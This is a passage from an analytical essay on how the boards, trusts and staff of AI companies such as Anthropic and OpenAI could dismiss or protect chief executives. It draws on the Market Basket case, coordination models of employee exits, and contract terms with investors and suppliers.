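The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect to dismiss him, or replace them with four who would. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it could do this only through those directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

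This assumes the trust has filled its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists only three directors chosen by the trust as of early October, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and nobody had replaced him. The other three were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

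Amodei would surely have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal. But a motion that gets three votes out of six fails anyway, so for at least four months the trust's directors could not have removed him without help from his sister or Razavi. On other questions that split the board evenly, such as whether to delay a model, he would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the vacant seat. A rule could end it automatically, for instance by giving the seat's vote to the remaining trust-appointed directors after 60 days.

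If the board dismissed Amodei, the founders could vote to keep him on as a director. They cast most of the general votes, so they could also try to remove for cause the trust's directors who had voted him out. A court that followed *Campbell v. Loew's* might well undo such a removal, but until it did, nobody would be certain who was on the board.

The leader's family also has a say in who joins the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She can't choose the directors the trust elects, but the trustees have other jobs and may come to rely on the company to suggest candidates. The board's safety and risk committee looks more independent. In October its members were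 Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The prospectus sets out what happens when the founders stop controlling the vote, but Anthropic has not publicly named a successor to Amodei as chief executive. It's also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a decision.

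### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic first described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it said shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lists three ways to amend it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe". The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, and Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the later threshold as 85% of the votes.

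Critics focused on the third route. They suspected that the trust might be powerless, because outsiders could not read the agreement and a few big investors might hold enough votes to cancel it. The trust was also meant to gain its board seats slowly, starting with one director out of five.

By October 2026 the charter had no such route. It allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed, loops found. Any power to overrule the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Nineteen days later Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

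Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but that neither group can do it alone. Public investors can't do it either, and Amazon and Google don't have votes on most matters. Even if a majority of all shareholder votes were enough, it would have to include the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes.

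The old criticism has therefore turned out half right. Critics mainly feared that investors who want faster profits would get rid of the trust by outvoting it, and investors can no longer do that. But the people who can overrule the trust are the chief executive's co-founders and the people who work for him, so it is much less well protected from the leader it is supposed to check than from investors.

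The employees have a reasonable claim to a vote, since they understand the technology better than almost any shareholder and many joined because of the company's mission. But they also depend on the leader, who can influence hiring and firing and therefore who holds Class E shares. An employee who joins a rival loses those shares, according to Rijo. This keeps competitors from gathering votes, but it also takes the vote from anyone who leaves for a rival over a safety dispute.

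If Anthropic's employees backed Amodei as solidly as OpenAI's backed Altman in 2023, and most of the founders agreed, the employees and founders would have a lawful way to overrule the trustees who had brought about his removal. The trustees have to consider this before they act, so counter-removal can weaken their threat to remove a chief executive even if nobody uses it.

Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei vote the shares of two charities. Those votes make little difference while the founders agree, because the founders win every general vote. If the founders deadlocked, the Class A votes would decide the outcome, and Amodei would control more of them than his own stake gives him.

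### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and has power over the company's directors. That power took its present form in October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy both that the nonprofit was not giving away its assets. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware's attorney general stated that she did not object, subject to conditions.

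One of those conditions goes further than ordinary PBC law by barring the commercial company's directors from considering anything but the mission on questions of safety and security. A director who voted to dismiss a chief executive over safety, even one who was making the company money, would therefore not need to show that the decision balanced the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

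The memorandum with California also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It can thus overrule the chief executive, who normally decides on releases, without anyone having to dismiss him. Anthropic's published rules do not seem to include an equally explicit power.

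Nobody outside the Foundation can vote its directors out. Its board chooses its own successors, as at most charities without members, so OpenAI's investors and employees have no formal way to overrule it. An attorney general could sue directors for betraying the charity's purpose, but this remedy is for serious breaches and would probably take months or years. On paper, the Foundation is therefore safer from counter-removal than Anthropic's trust.

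The OpenAI Foundation's weakness is that many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, as Altman did when the structure took effect. If the Foundation removed the commercial company's directors for failing to control him, most of the Foundation directors voting might be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

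Two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as an observer. The two can't outvote their colleagues. But Christiano can hear what the commercial directors hear without depending on Altman to pass it on, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had no such observer.

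If the two boards were completely separate, the Foundation's directors would never attend the commercial board's meetings and could know as little about the company as Toner did in 2023. It seems better to give a majority of the Foundation's directors no vote on the commercial board but let several of them observe its meetings. Most of the directors deciding whether to remove a leader would then have the information they need and no seat on the commercial board to lose.

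OpenAI may also try to renegotiate its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. Fried, a governance expert quoted in Fortune (2026), was not much troubled when OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation still had to focus on safety and kept its veto. He worried more that OpenAI's structure might make it hard to sell shares at a good price, in which case he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI would have to convince two elected officials, which is harder than convincing its own directors, but those officials may also care about jobs and tax revenue.

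OpenAI has not published an order of succession for its chief executive. Outsiders also can't see much of what the two boards and the safety committee decide. Aprill said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little.

### Companies without a separate removing body

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have no trust or foundation that can dismiss their leaders over safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chief executive and chair, owns about an eighth of the company but has around 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The board can legally dismiss him, but he can replace the directors who do so. Shareholder proposals to end the ten-vote shares have repeatedly failed because he has enough votes to defeat them.

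Meta planned for the end of founder control in much the same way as Anthropic. Under the terms it published for its 2012 stock market listing, when it was still called Facebook, the board becomes staggered and shareholders can remove directors only for cause once the shares with extra votes no longer make up a majority of the voting power. The company also warned investors that if Zuckerberg still controlled it when he died, control could pass to whomever he had chosen. Meta has not said who would then run the company.

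Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, differs in that its controlling founders no longer run it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half the votes, though neither has a majority alone. They gave up their executive posts in 2019, when Sundar Pichai became chief executive. Pichai can lose his job if the founders lose confidence in him, so founder control makes Alphabet's leader easier to remove. This helps safety only if the founders care about it more than the leader does, and nobody else could make them act.

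Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive and holds a large majority of its votes, so any attempt to dismiss him would have to overcome his own votes. xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law until it gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware's rulings on removal don't bind it. Since 2025, Texas has also allowed companies to require that shareholders own up to 3% of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth a trillion dollars, a 3% stake would be $30 billion. In Delaware, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over a listed PBC's duties.

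Smaller laboratories publish much less. According to press reports in 2025, Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines, the company she started after leaving OpenAI, counts for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined. If so, the board couldn't dismiss her without her consent unless a conflict of interest kept her from voting. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded and now runs, has not published who can remove him. The charters of such companies are on file with the state, but the bylaws and shareholder agreements that might show who can remove a leader usually aren't.

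### Does founder control protect the mission?

The case for founder control is clearest at a company that may have to give up profit. Anthropic's directors might one day need to hold back a model while competitors sell similar ones. Shareholders who had paid $83 a share would have a strong reason to elect new directors, but under the present structure they can't. A rival or a hostile government also can't quietly buy control of the board on the stock market. An AI company with huge computing bills might also face demands like those of MPower's lenders. Anthropic could still agree to such a deal, but only with the consent of its founders, who started the company for reasons other than money.

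The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the offering. Without supervoting shares, he and his colleagues would therefore have lost control to investors almost at once. To keep control through ownership, they would have had to hold on to shares they have promised to give away.

Critics object that this protects the mission only as long as the founders want to pursue it. Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and Wise replies that public shareholders will have to take this on faith. The founders also face the same competition as the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Preventing investors from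 interfering with that plan will not reassure people who think the plan itself is dangerous.

The founders' small financial stake makes both arguments stronger. People who own 2% of a company lose little when it gives up profits for safety, so they should find it easier to be cautious, but they also lose little if they run it badly or use it for their own purposes. Founders who have given away most of their shares, even for generous reasons, are the kind of manager Shleifer and Vishny worried about.

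Financial results can't settle the question. Companies with several share classes are increasingly common, and the finance professor Jay Ritter counts them as 41% of US stock market listings in 2025. Lichtenberg cites Ritter's finding that technology companies with such structures beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. So investors don't seem to have suffered much. But founders can usually demand extra votes only if investors badly want to buy, so the structure may be a sign that a company was already promising. A company can also do well for its shareholders while endangering everyone else.

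Much of the disagreement depends on which directors the founders' votes can elect. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder's votes elect the whole board, and the critics are right that no internal check is left. At Anthropic, the founders' votes elect only three of the seven directors, so the trust can still act against the founders unless the founders overrule it with the employees' help. Anthropic could have kept the protection from investors without that exception by giving the founders their 50.1% on mergers, shareholder proposals and the three ordinary seats, but no part in overruling the trust.

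### When somebody captures the removing body

The exception has a purpose, though. If a government, a wealthy investor or a group with strange ideas gained control of the trust, it could appoint four directors, dismiss the chief executive and install whomever it liked. Without a way to overrule the trust, the company's only defence would be the courts.

The trust has only five seats, with four filled in late October. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them can choose a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a majority could also drop a dissenting colleague within a year. Frazier called choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and the trustees now consult Anthropic when they pick new ones. The company's involvement keeps out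 people who oppose the mission, but may favour candidates the company finds easy to work with.

Trustees can be captured without bribery or threats if they depend on a leader's staff for expert advice. The trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its members could easily recognise fraud or abuse of power, but they would probably rely on experts to judge whether a model is dangerous. If those experts all work for Amodei, he has a good deal of influence over what the trustees believe. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance notes that the trustees are entitled to advance notice of some major company decisions,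 but this helps only if they can assess what they receive.

How trustees leave matters, as it does with central bank governors. Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, as a trustee, but he was not among the four trustees in October. A trustee may leave for many innocent reasons. A rule that departing trustees publish a short statement, and say whether anyone at the company asked them to go, would make it easier to tell those reasons from pressure.

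The Fortune article compares OpenAI's Foundation with the independent board at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed that the board would look after the company's social mission. In 2025 the board complained in court that Unilever had removed the chief executive without the consultation it had agreed to. Later that year the new parent company, Magnum, introduced term limits that disqualified the board's chair. Because term limits are a normal part of good governance, a general ban on interference is unlikely to prevent this kind of counter-removal. An AI company's charter could instead say that new eligibility rules never apply to people already serving.

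Whether anyone should be able to overrule a trust depends on how often they would use that power wrongly. Suppose that founders and staff would reverse 90% of wrongful removals and 60% of justified ones, since they tend to like the leader. Let *c* be the chance that a removal by the trust is wrongful. If both mistakes do equal harm, the power to overrule is worth having when

0.9c > 0.6(1 − c)

which means that *c* must be above 40%. If leaving a dangerous leader in charge is four times as bad as losing a safe one, *c* must be above 73%. And if staff are so loyal that they would reverse both kinds equally often, their decision gives no information about whether the trust was right, and the figure rises to 80%. A trust that is wrong so often should not have the power to choose a board in the first place.

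A slower override would avoid most of this problem. The founders and employees could have the power to replace the trustees, and so rescue the company from a captured trust, but only by two votes held perhaps six months apart. They could not use this power to reinstate a leader whom the board had already dismissed. A captured trust could do a lot of damage between the two votes, so the charter could stop it from selling the company or loosening its safety rules during that time.

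An outside body might be a better judge than the staff because it wouldn't work for the leader. The attorneys general have a similar role at OpenAI, though they can also come under political pressure, as Nvidia's directors did. Any overseer needs oversight too, but whoever designs the arrangement can at least avoid leaving the final check to the chief executive's friends and employees.

The table compares the arrangements at the seven companies. None has publicly named a successor to its chief executive, so the succession column covers only what happens to control.

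| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can replace those people | Public rule on the succession of control | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board; the trust elects four of seven directors | The trust and the founders elect directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Founders' share ends when fewer than three remain for 90 days, then a staggered board | Blacked-out parts of commercial contracts; what the trustees discuss |
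| OpenAI | The commercial board | The Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The Foundation keeps its rights unless the 2025 terms change | Most decisions of the two boards and the safety committee |
| Meta | The board, though Zuckerberg can replace it | Zuckerberg | He can pass on his votes; a staggered board once the special shares lose their majority | The board's plans for replacing him |
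| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin, if they agree | None for a founder's departure beyond the terms of the shares | The board's plans for replacing the chief executive |
| SpaceX, with xAI | In practice, nobody against Musk's will | Musk | None that names who would control his votes | The board's plans for replacing him |
| Thinking Machines | Reportedly nobody without Murati's consent | Not public | None | Nearly everything |
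| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | None | Nearly everything |

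## Staff, investors and suppliers as an informal veto

As OpenAI's board found in 2023, a lawful removal can fail if enough employees, investors or suppliers threaten to withdraw at once. Each is guessing what the others will do, so a company can collapse after a removal that most of its staff would have accepted.

### When staying stops making sense

Take an employee on the morning after a dismissal. Staying is worth V to her if the company survives and nothing if it collapses. Leaving is worth W either way. If she puts the chance of collapse at p, staying is worth (1 − p)V on average, so she leaves when

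p > 1 − W/V

With V at 100 and W at 60, she leaves once she thinks collapse is more than 40% likely. If nobody is recruiting and W is only 20, she stays until her estimate passes 80%.

Her estimate depends largely on what her colleagues will do, and they are making the same calculation. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and with W at 60 it has two stable outcomes. If everyone expects the others to stay, collapse looks unlikely, so they all stay and get 100 each. If everyone expects the others to leave, they all leave and get 60 each, though they would all have preferred 100.

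Suppose she has no idea how many people will leave, so she treats every share of the staff from none to all as equally likely. If the company can survive losing up to half its staff but no more, she puts the chance of collapse at 50%, so she leaves when W is 60 but not when it is 20. If losing 15% would make the company collapse, she puts the chance at 85% and leaves in both cases. An AI laboratory whose main model depends on a few dozen people is probably closer to the 15% case.

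A rival's job offer makes leaving more valuable to an employee. Microsoft made such an offer to OpenAI's whole staff in 2023, and Fortune (2023) reports that other companies were also trying to hire them. An offer to everyone is more powerful than the same number of separate offers, because a research team is worth more together. Suppose an employee values staying at 100 if the company survives and 0 if it collapses. Leaving is worth 40 to her if the company survives, but 90 if it collapses and the whole team ends up at the same rival. She then leaves when she thinks the chance of collapse is above 40%. If leaving were worth 40 in both cases, she would stay until she thought the chance was above 60%.

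If a share sale depends on the leader, V falls when the leader goes. The table assumes that 40 of the original 100 comes from such a sale.

| Situation after the dismissal | V | W | She leaves when the feared chance of collapse exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale goes ahead, no rival offer | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Sale cancelled, no rival offer | 60 | 20 | 67% |
| Sale goes ahead, rival offer | 100 | 60 | 40% |
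| Sale goes ahead at three-quarters of the price, rival offer | 90 | 60 | 33% |
| Sale cancelled, rival offer | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Losing the sale matters fairly little by itself, but if a rival has also made her an offer, it leaves her with no financial reason to stay once she sees any risk.

A public letter changes p instead. Suppose the staff consist of five equal groups that will leave when the feared chance of collapse passes 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% respectively, and each group's departure adds 15 points to everyone's fear. If the fear starts at 19%, nobody leaves. If it starts at 25%, the first group leaves and raises it to 40%, which makes the second group leave, and so on until everyone has left. A letter can raise the fear by those few points. It also lets people say they would leave without having to quit. Once the leader's return looks likely, refusing to sign becomes a risk too,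 so more people may sign than would actually leave.

The model doesn't account for employees who want the old leader back. They may stop work or threaten to leave even if they have nowhere better to go, because they expect to return when the body that removed the leader gives in.

### Market Basket, 2014 and 2025

Market Basket's directors dismissed Arthur Demoulas twice, eleven years apart. After the first dismissal, a revolt won him his job back by the end of the summer, but he did not return after the second.

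The grocery workers of 2014 refused to work until Demoulas returned, rather than leaving for better jobs. They had reasons to be loyal, since the chain shared its profits with them. But Laster doubts that the revolt was spontaneous. Before his dismissal, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Laster says Demoulas directed the walkout only in the sense that Henry II ordered the killing of Thomas Becket. The revolt ended when Demoulas and his sisters borrowed money to buy out the owners who had dismissed him.

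The three independent directors who later clashed with him had studied these events. In August 2024 they asked him not to celebrate the walkout's tenth anniversary, but he let a large publicity campaign go ahead anyway. At a meeting in January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him, and two said they might.

To prepare, one director then asked an outsider whether he would serve as interim chief executive, and two asked a retired executive whether a walkout was likely. He doubted it. In April the directors heard from two sources that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to "choose sides". The directors also learned that Demoulas had, without asking the board, paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014.

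Three directors hired a law firm and, through it, three public relations firms, and drafted suspension letters and press statements. They expected a fourth director to warn Demoulas, so they formed a committee that excluded that director. On 28 May 2025 two of the three handed Demoulas his suspension in person. They also suspended his main lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law, all on full pay, and explained the decision to the press the same day.

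Demoulas fought back through a publicist, whose firm set up a website that posted the directors' contact details. Some directors received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally employees until the company obtained an injunction. In August a newspaper column called for a boycott, and the campaign repeated the call. But a group of executives kept the stores running. The law firm reported on 2 September that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" plans for another walkout. The board dismissed him a week later and made the finance chief interim chief executive. By Laster's account, the company has done well since.

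Demoulas told the court that directors acting for his sisters had staged a coup, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grocery Chain CEO Claims Ouster Followed Dispute Over Budget* (2025). He called the walkout allegation a ploy to move more of the profits to his sisters, CNHI reports. Laster rejected the claim of bad faith. The directors had consulted the sisters, which the law allows, but were not under their control. They could act on rumours because the rules of evidence don't apply in a boardroom, and deciding how much to investigate first was part of their job. Laster thought it was prudent to hire publicists and plan in detail, and that the directors had a rational reason to exclude a colleague who might leak. But he warned that a committee that shuts out a director for a long time could be unlawful.

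The ruling establishes that the directors acted honestly, but it does not prove that a walkout was coming. The law firm that investigated Demoulas was already advising the directors and later represented them in court.

Several differences may explain why the second removal held:

- The sisters had no wish to sell, so Demoulas could not end the dispute by buying out the people who had dismissed him.
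- The directors suspended the likely organisers at the start. In 2014 the new managers dismissed eight organisers after the protests had begun, and the protests grew.
- A paid suspension during an inquiry gave the staff no final decision to overturn, and they had more than three months to get used to working without him.
- The directors had prepared for a revolt, and experienced executives were willing to carry on.
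- Employees who had been through one walkout may not have wanted another.

With only two cases, nobody can say how much each of these mattered. The owners' resolve probably mattered most, because a determined majority can wait out even an expensive protest if the company has enough money. A trust or foundation that can't sell its powers resembles the sisters in that respect, but it can't wait as long if the company's researchers have offers from rivals, which few of the store managers had.

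### OpenAI's staff against its president

Staff can also put pressure on a company's leaders. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Many of his employees disagreed with him. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the staff's own political donations were closer to Anthropic's side.

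*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff at the end of September 2026 that he had no plans to pay the second half. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, credits the employees with his decision. Its account begins on 1 June, when the chief strategy officer showed staff a blog post about the company's views on AI policy.

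Brockman gave up fairly little. The money was his own, the first $25 million was already gone, and he was facing criticism from outside. Meanwhile, he had been gaining influence at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he was building a new leadership team after several top executives left within a month. So the episode is weak evidence of whether staff would accept a leader's dismissal.

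A good part of OpenAI's staff opposed paying for looser regulation, even though it would presumably have helped the company grow. This suggests that AI employees don't always side with their leaders or favor whatever raises their share price. A company that made its employees powerless to protect its board would also lose this kind of pressure on its executives.

### Paying people to stay

Companies in California generally can't use the most direct way to prevent an exodus, which is to forbid employees to join a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost all such contracts, and since 2024 the ban has applied regardless of where the employee signed. Companies can still protect trade secrets, but this doesn't stop researchers from using their general skills elsewhere. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers to stay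 out of the industry for up to a year.

Threatening to take back what employees have already earned works badly too. In 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI dropped exit terms that put former employees' vested shares at risk.

A *retention award* is a payment to employees who stay for a fixed period, such as six months after any change of chief executive. The award can be smaller if employees would receive it even after a collapse. Suppose that V is 100, W is 60, and an employee puts the chance of collapse at 60%. Staying is then worth 40 to her. If the company would be unable to pay the award after a collapse, she discounts it by 60%, so it must exceed 50 to keep her. If the money is held in a separate account and she would receive it even after a collapse, provided she had stayed until then, it only needs to exceed 20.

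The company can pay only the people most likely to leave. In the example with five groups, these people had outside offers worth 80, and staying was worth 75 to them when the fear was at 25%. A protected award of slightly more than 5 would keep them, and since nobody else would leave unless they did, it would prevent the whole chain of departures. But these people are hard to identify, and colleagues who get nothing may resent the award.

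The body that can remove the leader should decide who receives retention awards, because a leader can use them to buy loyalty. It should also set up the awards in advance, so that payment follows automatically from a change of leader and doesn't look like a bribe. Since January 2026, California has restricted contracts that make workers repay money when they leave, so it is safer to pay at the end of the retention period than to pay first and try to recover the money.

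Share sales need similar protection. Before a sale, the buyers could agree not to withdraw if the chief executive changes, though they may be entitled to a lower price. In the table, an employee with a rival offer would still tolerate a 33% chance of collapse if the price fell by a quarter. Buyers will want something in return, since they may be investing partly because of the leader.

A stock market listing reduces the problem. Employees can keep their vested shares whether they stay or leave, and can sell them without the company's help once any initial ban on selling ends. If the share price falls after a dismissal, they lose the same amount either way, so the fall shouldn't affect their decision to leave, though it may still make them angry enough to sign a letter. Anthropic is already listed and OpenAI expects to be, so share sales may matter less in the next dispute than they did in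 2023.

### Terms with investors and suppliers

Investors and suppliers face a version of the employee's problem. An investor who puts in the next billion will lose it if the others hold back, and a supplier who delivers on credit may never get paid.

Investors sometimes insist on a *key-person clause*, which lets them stop funding the company, or even demand repayment, if a named person leaves. If that person is the chief executive, the clause gives investors something close to a veto over dismissal. The chief executive also has a reason to agree to the clause, because it makes dismissal expensive for the company. The charter should therefore require any such clause to be approved by the body that can remove the chief executive.

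Investors reasonably want some protection, so a complete ban might make funding more expensive or drive them away. A compromise could let them pause new payments but never reclaim old ones. The pause would end when the company appointed a qualified successor, or after six months at the latest. The clause could also name a group of, say, five senior people and apply only if three of them left. This would protect investors against the loss of the team without making one person indispensable. But if the whole team followed a dismissed leader out, investors could still stop paying just when the company most needed money.

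An AI laboratory's most important supplier is usually its computing provider. Their contract could bar the supplier from ending or slowing the service because of a change of leadership, and require a year's notice for ending it without a reason. The laboratory could also pay a few months in advance, so that the supplier would lose less if the laboratory collapsed, and spread its work across more than one supplier. But a laboratory that needs twice as much computing next year would still depend on the supplier's goodwill for any capacity the contract doesn't cover.

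Large computing suppliers may also be competitors that want to hire the laboratory's staff. A laboratory could ask a supplier to promise not to recruit its employees, but the law limits such promises. California's courts judge restraints between businesses partly by their effect on competition, and in 2010 the US Justice Department took action against Apple, Google and other companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees. A supplier's promise not to make an offer to the whole staff for 90 days after a removal might be narrow enough to be lawful, but a promise never to hire any of them probably would not be. Neither promise would stop other companies from making offers.

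### The first day

Market Basket's directors had their letters and statements ready before they acted. An AI company can go further by preparing drafts for staff, investors and suppliers every year, when no dispute is under way. The drafts should cover who is in charge, whether pay and share sales continue, and when people will hear more.

Good information mainly lowers p, the chance of collapse that employees fear. If p falls from 50% to 30%, employees with outside offers worth 60 will stay, but those with offers worth 80 will still leave. A company therefore probably needs retention awards for a few people and clear communication for everyone else. It should give the whole staff the facts at one meeting, because each employee cares about what the others believe and can see there that they have heard the same facts. It also helps if respected researchers announce at the meeting that they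 are staying, provided they mean it.

The directors should say in public only what they can prove. A Market Basket director told a newspaper that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than lose control. At trial the director admitted that he had heard this second-hand and didn't know from whom. Laster didn't hold it against him, but employees who already distrusted the board might have.

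Staff should also know, long before any dispute, that the body that can remove the leader may put safety ahead of the value of their shares. A company could explain this to every new employee and hold a yearly drill for a change of leader. Some people would be alarmed and not join, but they would probably have been among the first to leave after a real removal.

### A check on boards, or a price on safety?

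People who welcome the informal veto argue that boards make mistakes and that employees often know more than directors do. Hundreds of employees see how a leader behaves every day, while four directors can be enough to dismiss a chief executive. A leader whom nearly all the staff want to keep may well be good at the job. If a board can't persuade the people who have to carry out its decision, that is at least a warning that it may have missed something.

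Critics reply that many employees hold shares that gain value if the company moves fast, while the public bears most of the risk. Investors also have a financial stake. Fortune quotes Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who believed that the 2023 dispute had "set back the promise of artificial intelligence", but his own money was at stake. A leader may also have won employees' loyalty with promises. On this view, a board that gives way whenever the staff revolt can oversee the leader only on matters where the staff have nothing to lose.

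Market Basket gives both sides some support. The workers were right in 2014 that Demoulas was an excellent operator, and the company did well for another decade. But he went back to ignoring the board, so the next directors faced the problem that had led to his first dismissal. The workers were much better placed to judge how he ran the stores than what he kept from his directors.

Engineers at an AI company may be better able than any director to judge whether a model is dangerous, so their objections should worry a board that thinks it is. But most of them don't witness the leader's dealings with the board, so they are less able to judge whether the leader lied to it. The informal veto is therefore hardest to defend when the board removes a leader for deceiving it, unless the staff have seen the evidence.

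How employees express their view also matters. In an invented example, a removal has a 30% chance of being mistaken. If staff would write a mass letter after 95% of mistaken removals and 85% of justified ones, a letter raises that chance only to 32%. If a group of employees who read the evidence and vote in secret would oppose 80% of mistaken removals and 30% of justified ones, their opposition raises the chance from 30% to 53%. Directors might therefore reasonably ignore a letter with 700 signatures but hesitate when a few informed employees vote against the removal.

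### A formal voice for staff

German law gives employees a formal part in choosing and dismissing top managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, employees generally elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses those managers. A dismissal first needs a two-thirds vote of the board. If the vote falls short, a small committee of shareholder and employee members has a month to propose a solution, and then a simple majority is enough. If that vote also fails, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, gets a second vote. Employees can slow a dismissal and argue against it, but united shareholders can outvote them.

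An AI company could not easily copy all of this. Employee directors would hear about a planned removal before it happened, and some would depend on the leader for their jobs. A month of mediation would also be dangerous with the leader still in charge. Employees can give their views more safely after the leader is suspended and before the final vote.

A company could set up a panel of perhaps nine employees, drawn by lot from volunteers who don't report directly to the leader. They would read the investigator's evidence in confidence, question the investigator and vote by secret ballot. The company would publish the result, and the board would have to respond in writing but could still go ahead with its decision. Drawing lots makes it harder for the leader to fill the panel with allies. Guaranteeing that any planned share sale will take place would remove some of the financial pressure on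 panel members, though they would still own shares.

The panel could not replace the informal veto. US labour law protects many joint protests by employees below management level, so the company can't simply ban letters or walkouts. The law also forbids employers to set up staff bodies that bargain over pay or working conditions, so the panel should deal only with the removal. Still, colleagues on the panel who have read the evidence may be more persuasive than directors most staff have never met, and waiting for the panel's vote gives employees a reason not to leave in the first week.

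If the panel opposed the dismissal, a revolt would become more likely. Directors who expected the panel's opposition would be tempted to skip it, so the rules should bar them from dismissing a suspended leader until the panel has voted or a fixed deadline has passed.

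## A combined set of removal provisions, tested on hard cases

An AI company that wants a workable way to remove its leaders needs a successor list, a suspension procedure, protection for the people who act, and contracts with outsiders. These provisions can easily contradict one another. Since OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, legal scholars have published several proposals for governing AI companies, but most focus on who should hold power and contain much less about how a dismissal should proceed.

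### Published proposals

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) proposes that state company law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The committee, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies, would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They would recommend compliance rules to the board and require regular audits. The article covers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its main evidence that OpenAI's structure had failed is that safety researchers kept leaving, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for controlling very capable AI and left in May 2024.

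Such a committee would bring in expertise that Anthropic's trustees mostly lack. But Fan and Nguyen would let it only review and advise, not dismiss anyone. They also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates, which might give investors some influence over who checks their companies.

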